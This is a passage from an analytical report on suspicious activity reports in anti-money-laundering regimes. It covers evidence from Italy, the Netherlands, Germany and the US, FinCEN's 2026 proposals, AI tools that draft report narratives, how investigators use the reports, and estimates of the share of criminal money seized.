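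By this estimate, an inspected bank filed 3.6 more reports a quarter, or 18% of the average for all banks. Gara and colleagues judged the quality of reports by two scores. The bank gives each report a risk score when it files, and Italy's financial intelligence unit gives the report its own score from 0 to 5, based on an algorithm and its analysts' judgment. The table counts scores of 3 or more as high. The rows do not add up to 3.6 because each estimate was calculated separately.

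| Who rated the reports | Extra low-rated reports per quarter | Extra high-rated reports per quarter | Change in the high-rated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial intelligence unit | 1.6 | 1.7 | +3 points, which could be chance |
| The bank itself | 0.5 | 2.2 | +7 points |

By the unit's ratings, inspections produced about as many good reports as bad ones, so average quality did not change. The banks, however, gave their own reports higher risk scores. They may have learned to spot real risks, or they may have raised the scores to look diligent, and Gara and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The unit's ratings are more trustworthy here because a recently inspected bank has a reason to exaggerate. If banks did exaggerate, supervisory pressure made the scores less useful to investigators trying to tell strong reports from weak ones.

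Nearly all of the increase came from banks that the authorities had reprimanded or punished. An inspection that led to no further action added about one report a quarter, too few to distinguish from zero. Banks above the median size added roughly eight reports a quarter, compared with two for smaller banks.

The main weakness is that the authorities did not choose banks at random. They may have picked banks that were about to change their reporting anyway, and weighting by size and region corrects only for recorded differences. The preferred estimate also compares single quarters, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted.

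The raw averages are less reassuring than the adjusted estimate. Before their inspections, inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter, of which the unit rated 12 highly, or 55%. Afterward they filed 40 a quarter and the unit rated 19 highly, or 47%. The adjusted estimate is better evidence, because the raw averages depend heavily on a few very large banks and don't account for what happened at other banks. But the adjusted estimate's margin of error includes a fall of about two percentage points in the high-rated share.

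These results are consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that a bank that neglects monitoring will send better reports when pressure rises. Many of the Italian banks probably did neglect it, since half of the sample's quarterly counts were two reports or fewer and inspectors found faults at many banks. The study shows that supervisors can improve reporting where banks had been doing too little, but not whether they could do so at a large American bank that already files thousands of SARs a month.

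### More discretion in Italy, and more deterrence

In 2009, Italy also gave banks more discretion over what to report. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied the first four years and concluded that banks reported on weaker evidence than before, but that this probably deterred some laundering.

In their reasoning, a would-be launderer compares the chance that his bank will report him if he launders money with the chance that it will report him if he does not. As an invented example, suppose a bank has 100 launderers among 1,000 customers and can apply either a strict or a loose reporting standard.

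| Standard | Launderers reported | Honest customers reported | Total mistakes | Extra chance of a report from laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 48 | 68 points |
| Loose | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 100 | 80 points |

The loose standard produces twice as many mistakes but deters laundering more strongly. A regulator who looked only at the share of correct reports would choose the strict standard, and might allow more crime. So a fall in the average quality of reports does not prove the system is working worse.

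The argument assumes that each report brings the same expected punishment no matter how many reports banks file. Takáts disputes this, arguing that investigators pursue each report less when they receive too many. If he is right, the loose standard could lose its advantage once every bank adopts it.

The Italian data cannot settle the matter. For quality, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues relied on how the financial intelligence unit handled reports.

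| Year | Share of banks' reports the unit did not analyze | Share of analyzed reports it dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 2009 | 12.4% | 20.7% |
| 2010 | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| 2011 | 37.4% | 4.0% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 5.4% |

Dismissals nearly tripled in the first year and then fell below their old level, while the number of reports kept rising relative to banking activity. The team attributes the later improvement to a new computer system at the unit. The system could explain why the backlog of unanalyzed reports vanished, but that backlog was evidence of an overloaded office rather than bad reports. It is less clear that the system explains why analysts dismissed a smaller share of the reports they did analyze. Banks may also have needed a year or two to learn the new rules.

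Their statistical work on 103 provinces adds little. They compared the number of reports in each province with its drug crime, fraud and similar offenses to measure how much evidence banks demanded before reporting. This measure falls almost automatically when reports rise, so its close link with reporting is unsurprising. They also write that laundering rose when banks demanded less evidence, but their table of results has the opposite sign. By their own criteria, that sign would suggest that banks demanded more evidence than is best for deterrence. They do not claim cause and effect, and they infer the number of missed launderers from their model because nobody records it.

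### Why the results differ

Supervisors in these countries had different information. Because the Italian unit rates reports, it can tell whether a bank is sending low-value ones. It has also built an index that compares each bank's number of reports with the number expected from its business, customers and location. The index can identify banks that report too much or too little, although the unit did not use it to choose banks for inspection in 2012 and 2013. FinCEN's penalties against AmSouth and TD Bank, by contrast, were mainly for missed reports.

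Unger and van Waarden attribute most of the difference between the Netherlands and the United States to legal culture. They use the political scientist Robert Kagan's term "adversarial legalism" for a system in which harsh penalties and unpredictable courts make people cautious. In 2005, the United States had 373 lawyers per 100,000 people, compared with 84 in the Netherlands. Dutch officials wrote the 2005 reporting criteria with the banks' trade association and other industry groups, and Dutch inspectors preferred advice to punishment.

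This is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. American law shields banks from lawsuits over the SARs they file, so the threat comes more from regulators than from customers' lawyers. Dutch banks' reports also rose sharply later, much faster than a country's legal culture usually changes. Stricter supervision is a simpler explanation for that increase.

Feedback may matter as well. Gara and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Pok, Omar and Sathye of compliance officers in Malaysia, which suggested that training and evidence that the system works can improve compliance without heavier penalties. The study relied on the officers' perceptions, so it is weak evidence of what they would do. American banks seldom learn whether a SAR was useful, and a compliance officer who hears only about missed reports has little other information for deciding what to file.

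### The 2026 proposal on programs and penalties

American regulators are now proposing lighter penalties, which Unger and van Waarden doubted American politics would allow. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, which appeared on April 7, 2026, would change the rules for a bank's compliance program, which covers the policies, staff, monitoring and audits it uses to find laundering. It replaces a July 2024 proposal that FinCEN withdrew, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

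Under its proposal, FinCEN would assess separately whether a bank set up its program properly and whether it carried the program out "in all material respects," as JD Supra quotes the definition. A bank that never set up a proper program could be penalized for that alone. A bank that did would face serious action only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* lists examples, including processes that leave higher risks poorly covered and data problems that seriously weaken a bank's controls. Isolated or technical mistakes would not be enough, according to Subject to Inquiry.

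FinCEN would also gain influence over the banking agencies that conduct most examinations. The agencies would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of enforcement actions (Pillsbury, 2026), and FinCEN could comment on certain supervisory actions, according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. Under the proposal, as summarized in Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*, examiners and auditors should not substitute their own subjective judgment for that of a bank with a reasonable program. An examiner who would have reported the landscaper could not fault the bank merely for deciding not to.

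Three banking agencies issued a matching proposal for the institutions they supervise, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The comment period on FinCEN's version ended on June 9, and a final rule would take effect 12 months after release, according to K2 Integrity (2026). Gonzalez, Kleiner and Tsao (2026), in *AI And AML*, called the proposal the most significant overhaul of these regulations in a generation. As of September 10, FinCEN had not issued the final rule, according to American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026).

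The proposal would probably not have spared AmSouth or TD Bank their penalties, because their failures look systemic under any reasonable definition. FinCEN described a similar policy for its own penalties in 2014, and filings kept growing. If the rule changes banks' behavior, it will more likely do so through ordinary supervision than through public fines.

In Italy, reprimands and punishments increased high-rated and low-rated reports about equally. If American banks respond the same way in reverse, fewer supervisory actions would mean fewer useful reports as well as fewer useless ones. If large American banks are already reporting customers they do not suspect, as Takáts's model implies, most of the lost reports would be useless ones. The rule might let researchers find out which happens. Its limit on penalties applies to banks, so researchers could compare changes in banks' SARs with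 changes at casinos and money transmitters, as Gara and colleagues compared inspected and uninspected banks. They would still need a measure of quality, which FinCEN could supply by rating a random sample of SARs before and after the change.

FinCEN's November 17 proposal on the owners of corporate customers could work against this one. The text, open for comment until January 19, 2027, would state that banks can collect information on an owner's immigration status and work authorization but don't have to, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). The firm expects compliance difficulties. Banks could come to treat this permission as an expectation, as they did FinCEN's suggestion of 90-day reviews. A bank that asked would then have to decide whether to report what it learned.

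### When software writes the report

Software companies now sell tools that use language models to draft a SAR's narrative from the case file for an employee to check. FinCEN wants banks to use more of this technology. Its April proposal includes steps to support AI in compliance programs and to ease banks' fear of penalties for trying it, according to Pillsbury.

Lower filing costs make over-reporting more likely in Takáts's model, because the largest fine that still produces useful reports falls in proportion to the cost of filing. In the example from the previous section, fines between 1,075 and 6,724 led the bank to report only the transfers it found suspicious. If the filing cost halves, that range becomes about 993 to 3,362, so a fine of 5,000 would now make the bank report everything.

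The effect of software on filing depends on which part of the work it reduces. Eliminating the 49 minutes that FinCEN estimates for producing a report would save less than 4% of the 21.41 hours that the Bank Policy Institute estimates for the whole process. But most of those hours come before the decision to file, so writing the report is a large part of the work a bank can still avoid by not filing.

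By FinCEN's estimates, a non-bank that files in batches saves only 20 minutes by not reporting a routine case. If software took 30 minutes off the report, filing would be ten minutes quicker than not filing. But not filing would still be quicker if the software also drafted the note explaining why the firm did not file, or if the firm stopped writing such notes, which the agencies' 2025 answers allow.

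Existing evidence on the effect of lower filing costs is suggestive at best. The extra currency transaction reports that software vendors attribute to automation don't show that lower costs encourage defensive filing, because the law required those reports. In 2007, Dutch money transfer businesses sent 32 times as many reports as banks, and the share that the intelligence unit judged suspicious was less than half the share for banks. But these businesses had to report every transfer above €2,000, so the rule could account for much of the difference. Dealers in cars and diamonds sent far fewer reports, and the unit judged an even smaller share of them suspicious.

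AI could also improve the decision to file. In Takáts's example, raising the accuracy of the bank's signal from 90% to 95% lifts the largest suitable fine to 29,584. Even if the cost of filing then fell to a quarter of its original level, that limit would be about 7,400, still higher than before. Software that only writes reports brings the risk without this benefit, so a bank's regulator should care whether the software improves detection or only speeds up report writing.

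Drafting tools may also change how useful narratives are to investigators. They can fill in details that investigators want and hurried employees leave out. But a detailed, carefully argued narrative used to take effort, so it gave investigators some sign that the bank's suspicion was serious. Once software can write one for any customer, a defensive report may read just like a serious one.

Investigators can also use software. In Italy, the share of banks' reports that the intelligence unit did not analyze fell from 37.4% to 7.5% in a year, which dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute mainly to the new computer system. Better tools for reading reports may therefore offset some of the damage from receiving too many. In Takáts's model, though, cheaper investigation has the same side effect as greater harm from laundering, because the government also looks harder at unreported transfers.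 If the cost of investigating halves in the example, the range of suitable fines also halves, to between about 538 and 3,362.

FinCEN is thus encouraging tools that make filing cheaper while proposing to penalize banks less often. In the model, these changes can cancel out. If the filing cost and the expected fine both halve, a bank that faced an expected fine of 5,000 now faces 2,500. That is inside the new range, so the bank goes back to reporting only what it suspects. No change in fines could offset a much larger cut in the filing cost, such as the tenfold one in the previous section.

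## What investigators do with the reports

An investigator can use a bank report to find a new suspect or to learn more about an existing one. Suppose the landscaper's bank reports his three deposits. A tax agent reading new reports might notice this one, wonder whether the landscaper declares all his income, and open a case. Or the report might stay in FinCEN's database for years, until a detective who suspects him of buying stolen equipment searches for his name. The agent would not have opened a case without the report, whereas the detective was already investigating, though the report may save time or supply a missing fact.

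Most of the dispute over the value of bank reports arises because each side counts only one of these uses. Critics count the cases that began with a report, which are few, and defenders count the cases in which a search turned one up, which are many. Needless reports from defensive filing hinder investigators looking for new cases far more than those searching for reports relevant to an existing case.

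### Cases with a report, and cases that began with one

According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the investigations that IRS criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one Bank Secrecy Act report on the main subject, but only 11.7% originated from one. In about 77% of new investigations, then, a report existed on someone the agents had found in another way.

The 88.6% overstates what the reports contribute. It includes every subject with a report, whether or not the report helped, and two-thirds of the subjects had a CTR, which any busy cash business generates. A few reports may have been filed because of the investigation, as when TD Bank began reporting a Ponzi scheme only after law enforcement asked about it. The 11.7% probably leaves out cases in which an agent received a tip and pursued it because a SAR seemed to confirm it.

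The share also varies with the crime. From fiscal 2023 to 2025, the IRS opened 1,394 investigations into refund fraud and similar false claims, and 99% had a report on the main subject, compared with 63% of its 1,006 employment tax investigations. The difference is probably because banks see false refunds arrive and report them. If reports only reflected ordinary business banking, employers who evade payroll taxes should have had plenty of them too, since they run businesses. This suggests that many SARs describe the crime under investigation, although it does not show that the IRS learned of the crime from the SAR.

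For the FBI, FinCEN publishes only the number of cases with a linked report.

| FBI program, fiscal 2025 | Subjects named in SARs | Subjects with CTRs | Active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized crime and drugs | 1,353 | 737 | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 2,509 | 38.8% |
| Transnational organized crime | 581 | 400 | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 848 | 516 | 27.4% |
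| International terrorism | 279 | 154 | 15.1% |

Reports turn up more often in drug cases than in financial crime cases, so their use extends well beyond fraud and money laundering. But more than 60% of the FBI's complex financial crime investigations have no linked report. FinCEN says the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports, but not how many of those cases began with one. In fiscal 2023, 15.4% of all active FBI investigations had a linked report, according to FinCEN figures cited by regreport.info (2024). The higher shares in the table don't indicate growth, because they cover only five programs in which money tends to matter.

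The number of searches is an even weaker measure. Agencies searched the reports 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. The IRS's criminal investigators alone made more than 3.9 million searches and opened roughly 2,600 investigations, or about 1,500 searches per new case. Agents also search for older cases and for leads they later drop, but software must be running many of these searches.

### The claim of 275 investigations

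Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the small number of cases that begin with a report as a reason to end the Bank Secrecy Act. Anthony (2026) writes in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that institutions filed 28.7 million reports in fiscal 2025, and that these started only around 275 criminal investigations.

FinCEN gave the IRS results as percentages, so Anthony estimated the number of investigations by averaging earlier years, which gave 2,631. He multiplied this by 11.7% to get 308 investigations that began with a report of any kind, then by 89.3%, the share of those that began with a SAR, to get 275. He therefore divided SAR cases by all reports. The table repeats the calculation for each type of report, using his estimate of 2,631 investigations.

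| Report | Filed in fiscal 2025 | IRS investigations that began with one | Reports filed per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARs | 4.8 million | 275 | about 17,000 |
| CTRs | 21.5 million | 28 | about 760,000 |
| Businesses' reports of large cash payments | 420,400 | 5 | about 90,000 |
| All reports, including foreign account declarations | 28.7 million | 308 | about 93,000 |

The estimated total may also be slightly high. The IRS fact sheet refers to 1,710 investigations, apparently those whose main subject had a CTR. If these were 66.8% of the total, the IRS opened about 2,560 investigations, of which about 300 began with a report. Neither correction changes Anthony's number much.

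A more serious problem is that Anthony compares the whole country's reports with the cases of one agency. Even if every IRS criminal investigation had begun with a report, fewer than one report in 10,000 would have started one. The ratio mostly reflects how few cases the IRS opens. He also uses the FBI's 5,957 arrests to calculate a "success rate" of 0.02%, but this assumes one report per arrest. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards in 2025, or about 437 per case. Those are showcase cases, and an ordinary one presumably uses far fewer.

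The FBI's numbers support a milder version of his claim. Its five programs counted about 20,100 SARs and 18,300 CTRs on their subjects in fiscal 2025. If these were all different reports filed that year, they made up about 0.4% of the year's SARs and less than 0.1% of its CTRs. The great majority of reports filed in a year don't concern anyone the FBI is investigating in these programs, though other agencies use reports too, and some of the rest will matter later.

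### Why not get a warrant?

Anthony's best argument is that if most reports help only after the police have noticed a crime, there is no reason to collect them in advance when investigators could obtain a suspect's records with a warrant.

Law enforcement officials in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) described using SARs to find out where a suspect banks. Without a SAR, investigators may need surveillance or informants to learn which banks he uses before they can demand his records. A prosecutor then obtains a subpoena, and if the records point to accounts at other banks, the process starts again. One official said this can take weeks or months. A SAR identifies the bank immediately, and the bank must give investigators the supporting documents on request.

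FinCEN's *Compilation of Award Recipient and Nominated Cases* describes a search of this kind in Washington State. Agents watching a drug trafficking organization had already identified a money courier. They then found from the reports that the courier had been making multiple large transactions, which gave them new leads.

This is an argument about speed, and Anthony concedes that skipping warrants makes police work easier. The government also has another way to find a suspect's accounts. Under section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act, FinCEN sends banks a list of names about every two weeks, and the banks must report any matches within 14 days. In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies used this process to ask about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. Each request requires credible evidence against the subject and must concern terrorism or money laundering. A match identifies an account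 but doesn't give the history that a SAR's narrative can provide. Investigators could still do some of their searching this way if banks reported far fewer people in advance.

Investigators could not ask banks about someone they had never heard of, so finding unknown suspects is the use that depends most on compulsory reporting. It is also the use that defensive filing harms most. The 88.6% that defenders rely on covers work that investigators could more easily do by other means.

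### What users say

FinCEN's survey of people who search its database produces much more favorable numbers. About 1,400 users completed it in fiscal 2025, and 91% of them found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. 90% said it helped identify new leads, and 86% said it had been useful in opening a new investigation or examination.

The last number is compatible with the IRS's 11.7%, although Anthony thinks the two contradict each other. The survey counts people, while the IRS counts cases. An investigator who opened ten cases in a year, one of them from a SAR, could truthfully say that the data had helped open a case, though only 10% of those cases started with a report. Bank regulators also use the database for their examinations, which are not criminal cases.

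His other criticism is stronger. FinCEN warns in a footnote that fewer than 80% of users responded and that nobody analyzed whether the others would have answered differently. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022 had response rates of only 2% to 10%. GAO reports that in 2022, 1,301 of 13,425 active users answered the survey about the database, and 92% of respondents said the data had led to the detection and deterrence of crime. That is about 1,200 people, so the share among all active users could be anywhere from 9%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 99%, if all of them did. The true share is surely closer to 92% than to 9%, but the survey doesn't show how close. FinCEN's contractor had offered to analyze the problem for an extra fee, and FinCEN declined. In January 2026 it told GAO that it had requested such an analysis for its 2025 surveys.

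GAO's own survey, in its 2020 study, is much better evidence. GAO sent it to 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57% responded. It estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations from 2015 to 2018 had used bank reports in them. Among those who had started a criminal investigation, 59% had used reports while doing so. GAO counted everything from following up a lead to opening the case, so the 59% includes people who began with a tip and then searched for a report. This use may be common, and a count of cases that began with a report misses it.

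Some of GAO's questions made it easy to give a favorable answer. GAO found that 93% of those who used reports to start investigations had found relevant ones for identifying new suspects "almost always, frequently, or occasionally", but a single useful report in four years might count as occasional. The answers about alternatives are more informative. At least 74% of users said they either had no other source for the same information or had only a less efficient one. In GAO's later survey about CTRs, many agencies said SARs or bank records would have served about as well. These results are compatible because the 2020 question covered all the reports together, so a SAR could not count as a substitute for a CTR.

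Reports can also help investigators eliminate a subject or narrow a case. An estimated 61% of those who used reports in investigations had found one helpful in this way at least occasionally. Counts of arrests or convictions would not include this benefit.

### Why nobody can trace a report to a conviction

In 2021, Congress ordered the Justice Department to report each year how often bank reports contributed to arrests and convictions. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), none of the agencies the department contacted supplied those statistics. They said they had trouble connecting their use of the reports to case outcomes. FinCEN can see who searched its database, but according to GAO, as quoted in Money Laundering News, it "cannot connect" the searches to what happened in court.

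Because SARs are secret, a prosecutor may use evidence found through one without ever knowing it existed. An investigator may read a SAR, learn which bank a suspect uses, and obtain the account records, then give the prosecutor only the records. GAO estimated in 2020 that 44% of staff who worked on prosecutions had used bank reports for them, and officials thought that some of the others had relied on reports without knowing it.

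The Justice Department has carried out both of GAO's 2022 recommendations, and its second annual report contained more statistics. But GAO found in 2024 that the government still lacked complete data on the outcomes of its money laundering investigations. The Justice Department can track defendants charged under laundering statutes across several agencies, but the records are fragmented and may be incomplete. It planned to fill the gaps by expanding the database of a drug enforcement task force program, then closed the program in 2025. GAO's recommendation on outcome data remains open.

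Better conviction data would help, but would not settle how much the reports achieve. Federal courts handled 1,095 money laundering cases in fiscal 2024, 45% more than in 2020, according to Comsure's *Dissecting the U.S. Sentencing Commission’s Take on Money Laundering in FY 2024*. Banks' reports also increased over much of that period. But more laundering would increase both reports and convictions even if investigators never opened a report. Fleming's *Issues in measuring the efficacy of a suspicious activity reports (SARs) regime* concludes that statistical methods cannot yet isolate the effect of reports on crime, partly because crime also affects reporting and partly because data are missing.

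### The estimate that 80% to 90% have no value

Between 80% and 90% of suspicious activity reports are not useful to active investigations, according to a much-quoted estimate by Maxwell and Artingstall. The estimate comes from *The Role of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships in the Disruption of Crime*, their 2017 study of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank.

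The figure comes from interviews, not a count of reports. Hardy, in *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations*, quotes the study's explanation that past and present heads of financial intelligence units consistently gave numbers in this range. One country put the share at 97%, according to ACAMS Today. These officials knew their systems well, but they may also have wanted better reports from banks, which would have given them a reason to complain about quality.

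The word "active" also matters, because it makes the RUSI estimate closer to a measure of how many reports help investigators now than of how many will ever help. U4, an anti-corruption research center, describes the same reports as having "no immediate value". If the landscaper's report sits unused for five years and then helps the detective, it had no immediate value but was still useful.

If the estimate held for the United States, 10% to 20% of last year's SARs (480,000 to 960,000) would have been useful to active investigations. That is a lot of useful information, even though most of the reports would be of no current use. The estimate is also consistent with FinCEN's statement that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs by December 2019, since an investigator can review a report and find nothing useful in it.

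### How agencies look for new suspects

Teams of federal, state and local investigators meet monthly in each of the 94 federal judicial districts to look for new cases in the SARs from their area. At fiscal 2025 volumes, the average team would receive about 4,300 SARs a month. Reading them at two minutes each would take more than 140 hours a month.

Investigators therefore filter the reports. Officials told GAO that agencies often search narratives for key words or select reports by the type of crime the bank suspected, so a report's usefulness depends partly on its wording. For example, banks used varying terms for human trafficking, and the SAR form had no separate category for it until 2018. GAO estimated that 27% of staff who worked on trafficking cases had used bank reports for them, compared with 89% of those who worked on fraud. Filtering also does little to remove defensive reports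 that are worded like genuine ones.

The FBI goes further, using software to analyze every report it receives and sending the results to its staff for investigation. Another system searches the reports each month for information on open cases and emails the agents in charge. An estimated 68% of staff who used bank reports had at least occasionally found a relevant one through a referral or alert. Software lets an agency scan any number of reports, but an agent still has to check each lead.

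Many police forces cannot look for new suspects this way. In 2018 fewer than 1% of local law enforcement agencies had direct access to the database, and 21 of the 50 largest local police departments lacked it. A department without access can ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search for it, but state coordinators require a case number, so the department must already have an investigation. Only 4% to 8% of state and local police departments made such requests that year. FinCEN restricts access to control its costs and prevent misuse, and from 2015 to 2018 it rejected about 39% of the agencies that applied. Some reports therefore go unused because the officers who could use them cannot see them.

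Britain concentrates on urgent reports. The National Crime Agency receives more than 850,000 SARs a year, sends the most sensitive ones to investigators, and makes nearly all the rest available to law enforcement. WiredGov's *Publication of the 2020 annual report on the Suspicious Activity Reports regime* states that the agency passed on 11,406 reports about vulnerable people in one year, three times as many as the year before. A report that an elderly customer is being defrauded is useful only if someone reads it quickly. The same annual report credits the tax authority with £56 million from matching SARs against other data, which does not require reading new reports as they arrive.

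### When the readers fall behind: Germany

Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the customs service, analyzes reports and passes results to law enforcement. In 2017 it could not keep up. It still received reports by fax, which staff had to type into a computer system, and more than 30,000 piled up. The unit cleared them by July 2018. The government later told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that it did not know how the delay had affected prosecutions and that it kept no statistics on the matter.

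The backlog soon returned. Lawmakers wrote in a question to the government (Bundestag, 2020) that unprocessed reports had grown from just under 20,000 in January 2019 to about 46,000 that August. In September 2021 Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, told parliament's finance committee that no backlog remained, according to the Bundestag's *Missstände bei der Financial Intelligence Unit* ("Failings at the Financial Intelligence Unit"). The unit's leadership said so again in February 2022. Christof Schulte, the unit's head, credited a method that sorted reports by risk and a new AI-led system, according to the law firm Freshfields. The unit received more than 300,000 reports in 2021 and passed on more than 44,000.

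In October 2022 the finance ministry told the committee that the unit had not finished processing 100,963 reports from January 2020 to September 2022, according to a later question in the Bundestag. That is an average of about 100 for each day of the period. The sorting had marked these reports as relevant to risk, so the unit could not keep up even after sorting reduced the number that staff needed to examine.

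The unit had also kept the backlog secret from the Financial Action Task Force, which was evaluating Germany's controls on money laundering. Schulte resigned on December 15, 2022, a week after the government confirmed this, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *German FIU chief resigns as SARs stack up*. The ministry said he left for personal reasons, according to PYMNTS's *Backlog Forces Resignation of Germany's Anti-Money Laundering Head*. The ministry planned to clear the reports by spring 2023, at about 20,000 a month. Lawmakers asked in the Bundestag how the unit could do the work well at that speed.

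Delay does the most harm to reports that could have started a case. No detective will search for a person nobody suspects, and by the time someone reads the report, the money may be gone. American agencies depend less on a single queue because they search FinCEN's database themselves, so they can still find a SAR that no review team has read.

Germany then tried to reduce the number of reports by telling institutions to send only relevant ones, and filings fell in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto-Related Suspicious Activity Reports Jump 8% in Germany*. The financial intelligence unit passed on about 8% more analyses that year, although, according to FIU Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2024*, one analysis can combine several reports. But filings rose about 41% in 2025, from 265,708 to 374,693, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, while the number of analyses fell sharply. Boffa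 (2026), in *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*, connects the fall in analyses with a sharper focus on risk, so it may reflect stricter selection instead of a new backlog.

### Feedback and partnerships

The RUSI study recommended more cooperation between banks and investigators, partly because banks rarely learn which of their reports were useful. GAO found that FinCEN cannot give them full feedback because the agencies don't record how they used the reports. Britain's National Crime Agency does not routinely update filers either, citing the sensitivity of investigations. Many countries' laws require intelligence units to give feedback, but U4 notes that these laws often don't specify how or when.

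The Egmont Group's *EUII Group Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), a review of evaluations in one of its European regions, found common calls for better reports, clearer priorities and more feedback. It also suggested that countries may score better on effectiveness when police regularly use intelligence units' work to start investigations. Evaluators therefore seem to give particular weight to finding new suspects.

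If the analyst who handled the landscaper's alert learned that investigators seldom pursue reports of three cash deposits by a seasonal business, she could clear similar alerts with more confidence. But examiners would also have to accept that as a reason. Inquiries from investigators are poor guidance too, because they may come two years later or never, and a report nobody has used yet might still prove useful.

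FinCEN runs FinCEN Exchange meetings, where officials and institutions discuss threats such as fentanyl trafficking. Banks can also share information with each other, though filers mentioned such sharing in only about 1.4% of SARs in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN.

Banks could file fewer needless reports if they shared information with each other. The landscaper's bank would have a better reason to file if it learned that he also deposited cash elsewhere, but a bank might have no reason to file if another bank could explain a puzzling transfer. A banker told ABA Banking Journal (2016) that sharing had "eliminated unnecessary reporting" and made the remaining narratives more detailed. This is one banker's account, from a bank that chose to share, and it includes no count of reports before and after.

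Evidence on partnerships between police and banks is similarly limited. In Britain, the National Crime Agency (2026) says that a group of public and private specialists examining cross-border money flows supported four active investigations. It does not say how those investigations would have gone without the group. FinCEN's counts of meetings and shared reports also do not show whether partnerships produce better leads.

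FinCEN could test this with data it already holds, because it knows which SARs mention sharing between banks and its system records which reports investigators open. It could compare how often investigators open these SARs with how often they open others of the same year, type of crime and kind of institution. But banks probably share information mostly about their more serious suspicions, so a higher rate would not prove that sharing had improved the reports. A better test would invite a random selection of registered banks to join a partnership and compare their reports with those of the banks not invited.

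## How much criminal money is stopped, and at what cost

Investigators value bank reports for the cases they help build, but critics more often judge the whole anti-money-laundering system by the share of criminal money that authorities take away. The three best-known estimates range from 0.1% to 2.2%. Researchers calculated them by dividing the money that authorities seized, confiscated or recovered by a guess at how much criminals had earned or laundered.

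### The UN estimate of 0.2%

The oldest of the three comes from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). It starts from the $3.1 billion that 38 countries had seized in connection with money laundering in 2010 or the latest year with data. The US State Department had collected figures for 62 countries, and the study counts the other 24 as zero, whether they seized nothing or published nothing. North American authorities seized more than 80% of the total, so everyone else seized at most about $600 million. The total may leave out money that police took from drug dealers or fraudsters without a link to laundering.

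UNODC divided this by $1.6 trillion, its best estimate of the money laundered worldwide in 2009, and got 0.19%. The $1.6 trillion combines earlier studies, and UNODC's range of $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion alone puts the share anywhere from 0.13% to 0.26%. Counting only transnational organized crime lowers the laundered total to $580 billion and raises the share to 0.5%. UNODC conceded that such estimates indicate little more than orders of magnitude.

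It also noted that authorities seize more than 20% of the world's opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine, and asked whether launderers are so much smarter than traffickers. But seizing 40% of the cocaine still left a retail market worth $85 billion, so a high seizure rate does not mean that a policy is working. Farmers earned only about $1 billion of that amount, which suggests that traffickers can replace cocaine seized near its source quite cheaply. When police seize cash instead, traffickers lose its full value.

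### The European estimate of 1.1%

Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in its survey *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) that authorities provisionally seized or froze €2.4 billion a year from 2010 to 2014 and finally confiscated €1.2 billion a year. Transcrime, a research center, had put the yearly revenue of the EU's illicit markets at €110 billion. By these figures, authorities seized or froze 2.2% of that revenue and confiscated 1.1%, and Europol concluded that criminals keep 98.9% of their profits.

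Europol estimated the total amount seized in the EU using figures from 21 national offices that trace criminal assets, though only 16 to 20 of them supplied figures for any one year. The average amount reported was 0.018% of the responding countries' average GDP, and Europol applied that percentage to the EU's GDP.

Europol dropped the highest and lowest answers for each year when it calculated the average. The highest ranged from €4.4 billion to €9.1 billion, so in every year a single office reported seizing more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. Dropping extreme values makes sense for describing a typical country, but not for estimating a total. With those answers included, the offices reported seizing about €8.1 billion a year, or 7.4% of the €110 billion. That share may be too high, because offices value property by different rules and courts may return some of what police seize,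 but it is more than three times the published share.

Confiscation is a better measure of what criminals finally lose, but only 15 offices could supply confiscation figures. Courts usually confiscate assets three to six years after police seize them. In some countries, authorities return much of the seized money to victims before any final order, so it never counts as confiscated even though the criminals have lost it.

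Later publications have reused these figures without a new survey. *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020) reports that the European Commission relied on them in 2020 and still gave €110 billion as the current estimate of organized crime's proceeds. Europol's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023) put the share that police take away at below 2%. Europol's head, Catherine De Bolle, was asked about the claim that 98% of criminal assets are never recovered. She said the figure dated from 2016 and that no newer one was available, according to ICIJ's *Europol Pandora Papers report warns of parallel underground system*.

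### Pol's estimate of 0.1%

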